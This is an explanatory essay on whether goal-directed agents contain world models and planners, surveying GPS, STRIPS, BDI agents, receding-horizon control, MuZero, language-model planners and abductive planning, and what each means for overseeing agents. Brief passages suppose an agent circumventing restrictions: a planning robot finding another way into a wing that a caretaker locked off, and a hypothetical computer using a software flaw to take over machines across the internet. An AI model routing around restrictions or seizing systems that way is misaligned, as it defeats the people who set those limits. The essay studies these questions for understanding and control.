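# Whether goal-directed agents need a planner, and what that means for controlling them

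## Goals, world models and planners

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that brings about a particular outcome across varied circumstances. Examples include a courier reaching the right address despite roadworks and a cancelled train and, in a small way, a thermostat regulating temperature. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience have disagreed for decades about what a system must have inside it to behave like this. Some hold that it needs a planner, an identifiable process that forms possible courses of action, predicts their results and selects among them according to a goal. Others hold that well-tuned reactions to what the system senses are enough, a view whose best-known slogan, "the world is its own best model", came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1991. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe the dispute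 and then offer a mathematical answer to part of it.

The dispute affects how people can control an agent, meaning shape or limit what it does. They can try to work through its goal, its world model, its planner or its training, but they can edit a goal or inspect a plan only if the agent has one.

### Behaviour and structure

An agent's behaviour consists of the inputs, actions and subsequent events that an outside observer could record. Its structure is the internal organisation that produces this behaviour. The narrower term "agent structure" means an organisation with a world model, a representation of a goal and a process that searches for actions leading to the goal. Observers who see an agent pursue a goal tend to assume it has this structure, which is natural because people who pursue something usually have an idea of what they are after.

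An organism can behave as if it has a goal without clearly containing a goal or a world model. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims up a sugar gradient by swimming straight for longer while the concentration rises and turning at random more often when it falls. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that the available models of *E. coli* are simple dynamical systems with the occasional feedback loop, and that there is no method for reading goals or a world model off them. Watching the cell swim can't tell us whether it lacks these parts or has something that deserves the names but that we don't yet have a method for finding.

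*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) calls for a proof that any system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has a world model and a search process inside. Alex Flint replied with the case of a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses one undisclosed software flaw to take over machines across the internet. From outside, the computer seems to be pursuing control, but it is only running a script. Adam Jermyn answered that the script works only until someone patches the flaw, whereas an agent able to plan could find another. This is why "varied circumstances" belongs in the definition of goal-directed behaviour. An observer learns almost nothing about a system's insides from seeing it reach an outcome in one setting, and more from seeing it succeed while the obstacles change. There are conjectures, and recently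 some theorems, about how much more.

Wentworth defines structure in terms of modularity. In his sense, a search process takes in a goal, returns a plan, and interacts with the rest of the system only through that input and output. He doesn't specify how it finds the plan, so it need not list and score every possible action. Two systems that respond identically in every situation may still differ in structure, so he doesn't count a proof of behavioural equivalence as showing that a system has this structure.

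Flint doubted that the boundary would always be so clear. He described a procedure that draws a few candidate world models, weights each by how well it meets the modelling objective, slightly adjusts a plan to do better across the weighted models, and then repeats with new ones. It should reach the same plan as an agent that first builds a proper world model, though generally with more computation and without ever storing that model in memory.

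### The parts of an agent

Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short 2019 post in agent foundations, the abstract study of what agents are. *Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, traces its history. Garrabrant's description is roughly that a system with agent structure has a world model and a goal, and searches over its possible outputs for one that, according to the model, leads to the goal. He offered this as a starting point, and each of its terms needs a fuller definition.

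Poole and Mackworth use a delivery robot as an example throughout their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. In the section *Prototypical Applications*, it carries parcels, drinks and dishes between rooms that require keys, through doors that it can only push. The example here uses a simpler building, where the robot takes parcels from a mail room to an office by one of two routes. The short route takes two minutes and goes through a door that someone may have locked. The long route takes five minutes and is always open. If the robot finds the door locked, it has to come back and take the long route, so the whole trip takes seven minutes.

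The robot's world model is the information inside it that can be used to predict the results of its possible actions. *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter from the textbook's previous edition, describes each action by a precondition and an effect. For "go through the door", the precondition is that the door is unlocked, and the effect is that the robot is on the other side. When outcomes are uncertain, researchers use a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Richens and colleagues count any approximation of this function with bounded error as a world model. A floor plan that shows where the robot is but not what happens when it moves would not qualify.

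Other researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together among the things they call world models. It also notes that a world model need not capture everything. The robot's world model, for example, can omit the colour of the walls.

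In the simplest case, a goal is a set of states, here all the states in which the parcel is in the office. Richens and colleagues add a time condition, such as "eventually" or "at the next step", and put goals in sequence when one must come before another (collect the parcel, then deliver it). For a robot to have agent structure, something inside it must represent the goal states, and changing which states it represents must change where the robot goes.

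*Deterministic Planning*, from the current edition of the same textbook, defines planning as finding a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. A plan is such a sequence, which the robot considers before carrying it out. If p is the probability that the door is locked, trying the door first takes 2(1 − p) + 7p = 2 + 5p minutes on average, while the long route takes five. Trying the door first is therefore faster on average if p is below 0.6. The world model provides the times and the value of p, the goal rules out plans that don't end at the office, and the planner compares the rest. In a bigger building, the hard part is coming up with plans worth comparing. This step can be seen as abduction, which is inference from a result to assumptions that would produce it.

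### Policies and learning from reward

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. Every agent has one, whether or not it has a planner. A planner can compute the policy anew at each decision from a world model and a goal. The same policy could also be stored in a table with one row per situation, or in the weights of a neural network.

In reinforcement learning, engineers train the policy rather than write it. They let the agent act, score what happens with a number called the reward, and run an algorithm that adjusts the policy to increase total reward. For the delivery robot, the reward might be minus the number of minutes each trip takes. The reward is part of the training set-up, though, and the finished robot may not represent short trips, or parcels in offices, as a goal.

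Model-based methods learn or receive a model of the environment and use it to compute choices. Model-free methods do not use a model, and many instead store an estimate of how well things tend to turn out and correct it after each experience. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard correction as V ← V + αδ, where V is the stored estimate, δ is the gap between V and what the latest experience suggests, and α is a fraction that sets how fast V changes. Choosing from stored estimates takes less computation than choosing with a model but is less flexible.

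"Model-free" describes how engineers designed and trained an agent, but it is a poor guide to what the agent learned. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points to increasing evidence that agents trained this way learn implicit world models.

### Built-in planners, learned planners and no planner

People who talk about "explicit planning" often confuse whether a system has a planner with whether its designers built one in.

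MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a built-in planner. It learns its model of the game, but its programmers wrote the search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, that uses the model to find good moves. Anyone with the code can find the lines that do the planning.

A learned planner is one that arises in a network through training, without anyone programming it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit world model and no search code. Earlier researchers had noticed that it played better when it got extra computation before moving, which looks like planning. Learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement, so Bush and colleagues set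 a stricter test, which requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They looked inside the network, altered what they found there, and concluded that it passed. For the purposes of control, a learned planner of this kind is an explicit planning mechanism, provided that someone can find it.

Other policies, such as a table of responses, a hand-written rule or a network of trained reactions, don't use a planner. Somebody may well have planned on the system's behalf. For example, a programmer who writes "turn left after the lift" has thought about where the lift is. But that thinking happened before the robot was switched on, and the robot can't redo it.

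### What happens when someone locks the door

Suppose three robots have worked in the building for a year. The door has been open the whole time, and each delivers in two minutes.

The planning robot has a built-in planner and a map. The habit robot is the product of model-free training, which left it with two stored numbers for the mail-room exit, −2 for the door and −5 for the long corridor; it takes whichever is higher. The rule robot follows an instruction that a programmer wrote: go to the door and push, and if it doesn't open within ten seconds, turn round and take the long corridor. (The habit robot needs the same turn-round reflex, or it would stand at the door all night.)

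One evening the caretaker locks the door and sends all three robots a message about it. The planning robot updates its map to p = 1, compares seven minutes by the door with five by the long corridor, and takes the corridor on its next trip. The habit robot has no way to use the message. It goes to the door, loses seven minutes, and adjusts its estimate. If α is 0.2, its estimate for the door falls from −2 to −3, then to −3.8, −4.44, −4.95 and −5.36, so it makes five trips to the locked door before it switches. If its engineers turned learning off when it went into service, it never switches. The rule robot also keeps pushing at the locked door for as long as it runs.

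All three robots still deliver every parcel, so an observer has to log their routes to see that the planning robot stands out on the first morning. When the caretaker unlocks the door again, the planning robot returns to the short route once it learns that the door is open. The rule robot also returns to it, because it never stopped trying the door. The habit robot, if it had switched to the long corridor, stays there indefinitely unless it sometimes tries other routes at random. So an agent can cope with change without a planner, and a crude rule can do better than a trained habit if the rule's author happened to foresee the problem.

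Psychologists have run this experiment on rats. In the detour task that Edward Tolman made famous, an animal learns the shortest path to a reward and then finds a barrier across it. Russek and colleagues stress that model-based and model-free learning should produce qualitatively different behavior here. A model-based learner that knows about the barrier can choose correctly at the start of the maze without further practice, while a model-free learner generally has to travel from the start to the changed part first. Real animals adjust immediately only some of the time.

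Another test is to change the value of the outcome. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, explain that psychologists call an action goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and that result is desirable at the moment of choice. This use of the term is narrower, because it names a mechanism, as opposed to habit, and not just a pattern of behaviour. In one experiment they review, people learned actions that earned food, and the researchers then made the food less desirable. People with little training responded to the change but people with extensive training did not, so practice alone can apparently move the same behaviour from one mechanism to the other. The equivalent test for the robots is to move the recipient to a different office. The planning robot needs a new goal but can keep its map, while the habit robot's two numbers apply to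 the old office and are no longer useful.

None of these tests is conclusive. Suppose a lamp above the door shows red when it is locked, and the habit robot is trained with the door locked half the time. The robot will learn separate numbers for red and green, so it will turn away at the first red light it meets after training, exactly as a planner would. Russek and colleagues raise the same worry about animals, and describe mechanisms short of full planning that reproduce much of the flexibility usually credited to planning. A test can distinguish a planner from a habit only if it changes something that training left out, and for a large network it can be hard to tell what training left out.

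The difference affects what an overseer can predict and change. With access to the planning robot's map and goal, the overseer can mark the door as locked on the map, run the planner, and see which way the robot would go. Richens and colleagues list predicting behaviour in safety-critical settings among the benefits of access to an agent's world model. The overseer can also delete a corridor from the map or replace the goal without changing anything else. The rule robot is easy to read and rewrite, but it relies on its author having foreseen the situations it meets. If a trained network has no separate map or goal, or nobody has found them, the overseer can only test it one situation at a time and retrain it when it fails. But planners also carry a risk. If the caretaker locked the door to keep robots out of that wing, the planning robot may find another way in. Dovetail sees good news whether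 or not agent-like behaviour implies agent structure. If it does, observers could judge how agentic a system is from its behaviour alone. If it doesn't, there can be systems that perform reliably across many environments without the structure that makes agents dangerous.

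## How agents with built-in goals and planners work

The robots in the mail room had two routes to choose from, but planners usually have to deal with far more possibilities than a program can list, and the world may change before the agent finishes planning. Planner designs differ in where the goal is stored, where plans come from and what makes the agent plan again.

### Means-ends analysis and STRIPS

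Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s as a single method for many kinds of problem. The user gives it a start state, a goal state and a set of operators, which are moves that turn one state into another. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* also lists a procedure that identifies differences between states and a table that connects each difference with operators that may reduce it. GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, looks up an operator for the difference and tries to apply it. If the operator's conditions don't hold, GPS treats making them hold as a new problem and tries to solve it in the same way.

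For the delivery robot, the difference might be that the parcel is in the mail room and should be in the office. The table links a difference in location to the action of carrying. Carrying requires the robot to be at the parcel, so getting there becomes the next problem. Somebody has to supply the table, and GPS has no guidance for differences missing from it. GPS stops once it has a solution and doesn't act on it, so it never has to replan.

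Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, adapted the method for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS describes the world with a set of logical formulas. ATR(a) means that the robot is at location a, and AT(B, b) means that box B is at location b. The goal is one more formula, so "get boxes B and C to location a" becomes AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a). Each action has a precondition and two lists of changes. For pushing object k from m to n, they are:

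| Part of push(k, m, n) | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m) | The robot and the object are both at m |
| Deletions | ATR(m), AT(k, m) | Neither is at m any more |
| Additions | ATR(n), AT(k, n) | Both are now at n |

STRIPS treats everything outside an action's deletion list as unchanged. This avoids much of the "frame problem", the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change, which had limited an earlier planner to trivial problems. But the designers had to assume that only the robot's own actions change the world.

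*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) works through a small example. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from its formulas and fails. The proof could continue if the box were in R1, so STRIPS looks for an action that adds this formula and finds "push the box through the door into R1". This action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, which becomes a subgoal. "Go through the door into R2" would achieve the subgoal, and the precondition for this action already holds. STRIPS applies the two actions to its formulas in order, proves the goal in the resulting state and returns a two-step plan. In harder problems, several actions could help at each point, so the search branches into a tree.

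A separate program, PLANEX, carries out the plan. For each step, it stores the conditions under which the rest of the plan would still reach the goal. After every action it checks these conditions, working backwards from the end of the plan, and continues from the latest point at which they hold. It can therefore skip a step that has become unnecessary by chance or repeat one that failed. If the robot is crossing three rooms and finds the last door locked, PLANEX may be able to reuse the same general plan with different rooms and send the robot through a fourth.

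PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan only when no remaining part of the old one applies. Fikes and colleagues recognised that many execution problems would disappear if the system made a new plan after each step, but judged that "such a strategy would be too costly".

### Intentions as commitments

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a reason for sticking to a plan that applies to people as well as to slow computers. He treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which then shape the agent's further reasoning. His account became the basis of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the outcomes it would like, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

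*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its assumptions. Committing to a plan reduces how much the agent has to deliberate. Someone who has decided to pick up a book after a lecture no longer has to ask whether to get it and can work out how. If she plans to pay in cash, she can also dismiss the idea of spending all her cash at lunch. She can leave the details of the plan open until she needs them.

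In one agent design, a filter removes options that conflict with existing plans before the agent weighs them. An override lets some conflicting options through so the agent can respond to an emergency or an unusually good opportunity. If the override is too sensitive, the agent wastes time reconsidering plans it then keeps. If it isn't sensitive enough, the agent fails to make changes to its plans that it would have made if it had considered them.

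No setting removes both errors. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the override must take less effort than deliberation, and that an override that perfectly predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough along some single dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Someone with tickets for a Broadway musical might reconsider on hearing that a favourite artist is playing near home, before working out whether the concert is worth cancelling the hotel for.

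### Explicit goals with a plan library

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned these ideas into a cycle that a program can run:

1. Read the queue of recent events and list the options they open up.
2. Choose some of the options and add them to the intentions.
3. Carry out the next action if an intention calls for one now.
4. Add any new outside events to the queue.
5. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

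They call this version an idealisation because the logical reasoning it requires is not computable. Their practical version gets its options from a plan library, a stock of ready-made plans. Each plan has a trigger, a precondition, and a body that lists actions or subgoals. When an event matches the trigger and the precondition holds, the plan becomes an option.

Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system called OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time, including one for each arriving aircraft. Each aircraft agent had the explicit goal of arriving at an assigned time. It could in principle have done so in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but its library contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so it never considered the others.

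The agent that put the aircraft in order was "single-minded", meaning that it would abandon an intention if the relevant beliefs changed. It kept to its landing sequence until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate. Rao and Georgeff also define a blindly committed agent, which rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. An open-minded agent can drop a commitment when its beliefs or desires change.

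Suppose the mail-room robot has a library with two entries, one for the door and one for the long corridor, and prefers the door unless it believes the door is locked. When the caretaker's message arrives, the robot updates that belief and takes the corridor on its next trip. It does what the planning robot did, without predicting how long either route would take. But if builders open a third route, the robot can't use it until a programmer writes another entry, even if someone tells the robot about it.

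An agent can have explicit goals without generating plans. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan) describes means-ends reasoning in BDI systems as, in practice, adopting a "recipe" or pre-specified plan. If the plan fails, many BDI languages automatically try another pre-specified plan for the same goal. When none are left, they go back to the larger goal that this one served and look for an alternative way to achieve it. This gives the agent some persistence without requiring it to predict where a plan will lead.

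The line between selecting and composing isn't perfectly sharp. An entry can contain subgoals, which the agent fills in with further entries as it goes, so it may perform a long sequence that nobody wrote down as a whole. But calling this a planner in the full sense would be misleading, because the agent can start acting before it has chosen the later steps and without checking that the whole sequence reaches the goal.

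A goal in these agents can be just a commitment to perform some action. De Silva and colleagues call this a procedural goal, as distinct from a declarative goal, which describes a state to bring about. Several well-known BDI languages, including Jason and JACK, mainly use procedural goals. An agent with the declarative goal of holding a block abandons that goal when it learns that it already holds the block, whereas a procedural goal to pick up the block generally stays in place whatever the agent believes.

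Rao and Georgeff also note that engineers can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) without giving it a data structure for each. They chose to include all three because doing so makes a system easier to build, maintain and formally check. In an air-combat simulation, replacing FORTRAN rules with written plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

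Other designers have restored plan generation. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* describes architectures that combine the BDI cycle with planning algorithms. In *Planning partially for situated agents*, Mancarella, Sadri and colleagues use an abductive planner that builds partial plans while the agent senses and acts.

### Planning again after every step

Receding-horizon control, which engineers also call model predictive control, does what Fikes and colleagues thought too expensive. At each step the controller measures the current state s₀ and searches for the sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimises

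c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ).

The model predicts each later state from the previous state and the action taken. The function c gives the penalty for each step, and V estimates the total penalty after the last step. The controller carries out only the first action, a₀, then measures the new state and solves the whole problem again. The n steps it looks ahead are called the "horizon", which recedes because it moves forward each time the controller replans. Because c and V define the goal, an engineer can change it without changing the model.

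Without the estimate V, a planner can fail to act when its goal is further away than it looks ahead. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the door is locked, looks three minutes ahead, and gets a penalty of one for every minute until delivery. The long corridor takes five minutes, so every three-minute plan has a penalty of three, and the robot has no reason to prefer setting off over standing still. If V adds the minutes remaining at the end of the plan, the penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 for setting off and 3 + 5 = 8 for standing still, so the robot sets off.

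A receding-horizon controller always has a plan but, unlike Bratman's agent, isn't committed to it. It can therefore respond quickly to a surprise, provided it can compute a new plan before the next action is due.

MuZero also plans again at every move, using a model it learned. One network turns recent observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers that serves as an internal state. A second network takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. A third estimates from an internal state which moves look promising and how well things will turn out.

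The search procedure uses these networks to build a tree of possible futures. At each point in the tree it follows the action with the highest score, which in slightly simplified form is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average result of trying the action, P is the network's initial estimate of how promising it is, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the search has tried this action, and c sets the weight on exploration. With c = 1.25 and N = 10, an action with P = 0.8 and Q = 0.1 that the search has tried nine times scores about 0.42. An action with P = 0.2 and Q = 0.3 that it has tried once scores about 0.70, so the search tries the second action next. When the search reaches a new position, it adds the network's estimate of the outcome to the averages along the path. MuZero ran 800 of these simulations per move in Go, chess and shogi and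 50 in Atari games, and then favoured the action it had tried most often.

MuZero's search code is explicit, but its goal is harder to find and change. Training on reward has shaped the networks that predict reward and outcomes, and the internal state only needs to hold what those predictions require. An engineer who wanted MuZero to try to lose, or to capture as many pawns as possible, couldn't just replace a formula as with STRIPS. The internal state might not even track what the new goal depends on. An agent with a built-in planner can therefore have a learned goal and model that are difficult to separate.

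### Plans that a language model writes

Many agents built on large language models split planning from execution. A model first turns the user's request into a list of steps. In separate calls, the same model or a cheaper one then carries out the steps one at a time, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The surrounding program passes results between calls and controls when the plan is revised.

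Suppose a company asks such an agent to replace its old address throughout its website. The planning call might produce a plan to find the pages with the old address, edit them, test the site and report the changes. During the second step, the executing call finds that some of the pages come from a database, so editing them directly won't last. The planning call can revise the plan if the program passes this information back, but if the program returns only "step complete", the agent continues with a plan that no longer fits. The executing call also receives only what the program gives it, so it may not receive a restriction that the planning call took into account but didn't write down.

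The goal and the plan here are both text, so they are easy to read. The agent usually has no separate world model and relies on what the language model has learned about the results of actions. The planning call may produce a single plan without comparing it with others, and that plan may be a familiar recipe, much like an entry in a plan library. A written plan is therefore weaker evidence of a planner than the search tree in STRIPS or MuZero, and it may not determine what the agent does.

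Designers also face the long-standing question of when to replan. Replanning after every tool result requires more model calls but lets the agent respond to surprises sooner. Some agents use a single loop instead of separating planning from acting. The model chooses each action after seeing the last result and may keep a task list as it goes.

### Where the goals come from

In most of these designs, the goal comes from outside the agent. A user types it, an engineer writes a cost function, or training supplies a reward. De Silva and colleagues observe that most BDI languages do not support deliberating about whether to adopt a goal.

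*BOID** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) proposes a formal design in which an agent chooses goals and plans for them in the same component, rather than finishing the first job before starting the second. It extends an earlier architecture called BOID, short for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. BOID used rules that run from observed facts to goals, such as "if you promised to meet a friend, meet the friend", and left a standard planner to work out how to achieve those goals. BOID* adds rules that run backwards from a purpose, such as "in order to have dinner, buy pasta" and "in order to buy pasta, go to the supermarket". Starting from the desire for dinner, the agent follows these rules back and forms an intention to go to the supermarket. It also forms conditional intentions to buy pasta once it is there and to have dinner once it has the pasta.

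The direction of the rules prevents a form of wishful thinking. For example, an agent may want decaf coffee and know that it can have some only if the café has it. If the agent treats this as an ordinary forward rule, it can infer "decaf is available" from "I will have decaf", without any evidence about what the café stocks. In BOID*, availability is a condition the agent still has to check. The agent intends to have decaf if the café has it, but if it firmly believes there is none, it forms an intention not to pursue it.

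Purposes can also conflict. An agent on its way to meet a friend for lunch sees a drowning child. One chain leads from keeping promises to meeting the friend, and another from saving lives to helping the child. Because the agent ranks saving lives higher, it adopts the intention to help and reduces the priority of meeting the friend to zero. The ranking is visible, so an overseer could see why the agent changed its intention.

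However, the designer supplied both that ranking and the purposes themselves. The chains end in rules such as "save lives" that need no further reason. BOID* can work out new intermediate goals and drop old ones, but it doesn't explain where an agent's ultimate purposes come from. Pandžić and colleagues also describe abductive reasoning as "notoriously unsafe", because a rule that usually holds may not hold when an agent reasons backwards through it.

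The table compares the designs in their usual forms.

| Design | Goal | Model | Source of plans | When it replans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | State or test from the user | Operators | Means-ends search | Never, since it doesn't act |
| STRIPS with PLANEX | Logical formula | Formulas and action descriptions | Means-ends search, plus saved plans | When no remaining part of the plan applies |
| BDI with a plan library | State to reach or task to perform | Beliefs about the present, often without predictions | Entries that programmers wrote | Picks another entry after a failure |
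| Receding-horizon control | Cost function | Equations or a learned model | Optimisation over the next n steps | After every step |
| MuZero | Learned predictions of reward and outcome | Learned network | Tree search | At every move |
| Language model planner and executors | Text of the request | Whatever the language model has learned | A call that writes the steps | When the program asks for a revision |
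| BOID* | Ranked purposes, from which it derives further goals | Belief rules | Chains of rules from purpose to action | When deliberation revises its intentions |

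## Generating a plan as abductive inference

STRIPS works backward from a goal to actions that would achieve it. Some logicians hold that all plan generation is this kind of reasoning, which is called abduction. If they are right, a system that can infer the causes of its observations already has much of what a planner needs.

Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to show how abduction differs from deduction. If all the beans from this bag are white and these beans are from this bag, then by deduction these beans are white. Abduction starts from the rule that all the beans from this bag are white and the observation that these beans are white, and concludes that these beans are from this bag. They may have come from another bag, so the conclusion is only a hypothesis.

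The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* gives Peirce's later version of abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody can get a new idea this way, because A already appears in the second premise.

To apply the pattern to planning, replace the surprising fact with a goal and the hypothesis with a set of actions. Given background knowledge B and a goal G, the planner has to find actions A such that

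B + A ⊨ G, and B + A is consistent.

The symbol ⊨ means that G is true whenever everything to its left is true. The consistency condition is necessary because contradictory premises entail everything, including the goal. The background knowledge lists what each action does, and the planner looks up the actions whose effects match the goal. This partly answers Frankfurt's objection. The planner can combine known actions into a sequence that nobody has thought of, but it can't come up with an action that isn't on the list.

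### Planning as deduction

The earliest logical planner used deduction. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described a program called QA3 that found plans by proving theorems. In one example, an object is at position b in state s₁. One axiom says that if the object is at b in any state s, it is at c in the state push(object, b, c, s) that results from pushing it there. Another axiom says the same about pushing it from c to d. To get the object to d, QA3 tries to prove that there is a state in which the object is at d. The proof constructs such a state:

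push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁)).

Reading from the inside out gives the plan, which is to push the object from b to c and then from c to d.

QA3 uses only deduction here. Its axioms describe what would result from every possible push, so they imply that the final state exists whether or not anyone ever pushes the object. An abductive planner instead uses statements about events that actually happen. Its background knowledge doesn't determine whether the agent will go to the shop, for example, so it has to assume the trip.

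Whether planning counts as deduction or abduction therefore depends partly on how the logic represents actions, and one treatment can be converted into the other. Stone (1998), in *Abductive Planning with Sensing*, recast a deductive account as an abductive one, in which the program proves the goal and assumes actions as it needs them. This simplifies the search, because there is only one way to assume a new action but many ways to match a sequence of actions that the program hasn't yet specified.

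Green's approach had little influence on later planners because most researchers believed theorem provers were too slow. *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics* (2023) revives it with a prover that estimates which states are worth exploring. On several standard benchmarks, this prover was slower than two leading planners, Fast Downward and BFWS, but it found shorter plans and explored fewer states. The code for its estimates was not optimised, so the method could probably run faster than these results suggest.

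### Shanahan's abductive planner

The event calculus is a logic for working out which conditions hold at which times. Eshghi (1988), in *Abductive Planning with Event Calculus*, was the first to use abduction to solve planning problems in it. Shanahan (2000), in *An abductive event calculus planner*, then gave the task a precise definition and wrote a program for it. In slightly simplified form, the central axiom is

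HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂).

In words, condition f holds at time t₂ if an earlier action a brought it about at t₁ and nothing ended it in between ("Clipped" means that something ended it). Someone who knows which actions happen can use this axiom to predict what will hold later. A planner starts with the condition it wants to hold and uses the axiom to find actions that would bring it about.

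For Shanahan, a plan for a goal Γ is a set Δ of statements. Each one states that an action happens at some time or that one time comes before another. Together they must satisfy

EC + Σ + Δ₀ + Δ ⊨ Γ,

and the left side must be consistent. EC stands for the general axioms, Σ for the effects of actions and Δ₀ for the initial situation. Shanahan also requires different names to stand for different things, and assumes that there are no effects or events beyond those listed. Without this last assumption hardly anything would follow, since a thief might take the shopping on the way home. Even a plan that the program has proved correct comes with a guarantee only if nothing unlisted happens.

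His main example is a shopping trip for a banana, some milk and a drill. The supermarket sells bananas and milk, and the DIY shop sells drills. Going to one place ends being at any other, and buying something works only at a shop that sells it. A planner can reason as follows:

1. The agent must have the drill at the final time T. Buying it would bring this about, so the planner assumes "buy the drill" at some time t₄ before T.
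2. This purchase requires the agent to be at a shop that sells drills, so the agent must be at the DIY shop at t₄.
3. The planner assumes "go to the DIY shop" at t₃, before t₄. It also notes that nothing may end "at the DIY shop" between t₃ and t₄.
4. For the milk, it assumes "go to the supermarket" at t₀ and "buy the milk" at t₂, with t₀ before t₂.
5. The trip to the supermarket would end being at the DIY shop. If it fell between t₃ and t₄, the agent couldn't buy the drill, so the planner adds the constraint that t₀ comes before t₃. (Putting the supermarket after t₄ would also work.)
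6. The trip to the DIY shop would spoil the milk purchase if it came between t₀ and t₂, so t₂ must come before t₃.
7. The banana needs one more action, "buy the banana" at t₁, which must come after t₀ and before t₃.

The finished plan is to go to the supermarket, buy the milk and the banana, then go to the DIY shop and buy the drill. It leaves the order of the two supermarket purchases open because the goal doesn't depend on it.

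Programmers had already written planners that work like this. These planners keep a list of "protected links", such as being at the DIY shop from t₃ to t₄, check whether each new action threatens one, and move the action earlier or later if it does. These features appeared in Shanahan's program without his designing them, because an abductive prover has to recheck its earlier conclusions that nothing interferes whenever it adds an assumption. This is better evidence for the abductive view than the definition alone, which could just restate the planning problem in logical notation. The prover wasn't entirely general, though, because Shanahan built the event calculus axioms into it and adjusted the order in which it worked on subproblems, partly to stop it from looping.

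Shanahan also proved soundness and completeness theorems for a basic version of the program. Soundness means that every answer it returns is a plan by his definition. Completeness means that if a sequence of actions achieves the goal, the program has a proof available whose assumptions include that sequence. Whether it finds this proof depends on the search strategy. The programming language Prolog follows one line of reasoning as far as it goes before trying another, so it can loop forever on easy problems. Shanahan's practical version avoids this by looking for short plans first and gradually raising the limit on length.

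Both theorems require that the initial situation be fully known and that no action start and end the same condition at once. A more technical requirement restricts the variables in the rules, and one of Shanahan's examples shows what can go wrong without it. An agent is at a hardware shop with a drill. If it sells, it becomes rich but loses everything the shop will buy, including the drill. When Shanahan asks for a plan that leaves the agent rich and still in possession of the drill, the program returns a plan to sell. It finds that the agent isn't at home and wrongly concludes that the agent isn't anywhere that buys drills.

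The theorems are about whether the program matches the definition, so they don't guarantee that a plan will work if the axioms are false. They don't cover speed either, which Shanahan tested on a laptop of the time. A more efficient version of the program took 0.44 seconds to plan a shopping trip for six objects and 5.52 seconds for sixteen. He saw no sign that using a theorem prover added a hidden exponential slowdown, although the program did worse than newer planners on other problems, such as changing a flat tyre.

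### Plans and explanations

If a neighbour comes home with a drill, the axioms from the shopping trip can also explain how she got it: she went to the DIY shop and bought it. Shanahan mentions a similar double use in an example about a mail-delivery robot. If the program may make assumptions about which rooms the doors connect, instead of which actions happen, the same prover can work out the building's layout from a record of where the robot went.

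Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Assumption-based Reasoning*, use the same formal definition for explaining an observation and for finding a design that achieves a goal. If g is the observation or design goal, an explanation of g is a set of permitted assumptions that is consistent with the known facts and, together with them, entails g. They point out that a designer can select any design that meets the criteria, whereas someone trying to find out what is true can't choose the possibility they like best.

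The explanation "she bought it at the DIY shop" entails that the neighbour has a drill, but it may be false if a department store across town also sells drills. A shopper who plans to buy one at the DIY shop can't be wrong in this way, because she makes the assumption true by going there. Once she has a plan that works, she can ignore the department store, whereas someone explaining the neighbour's drill has to consider both shops until there is evidence against one.

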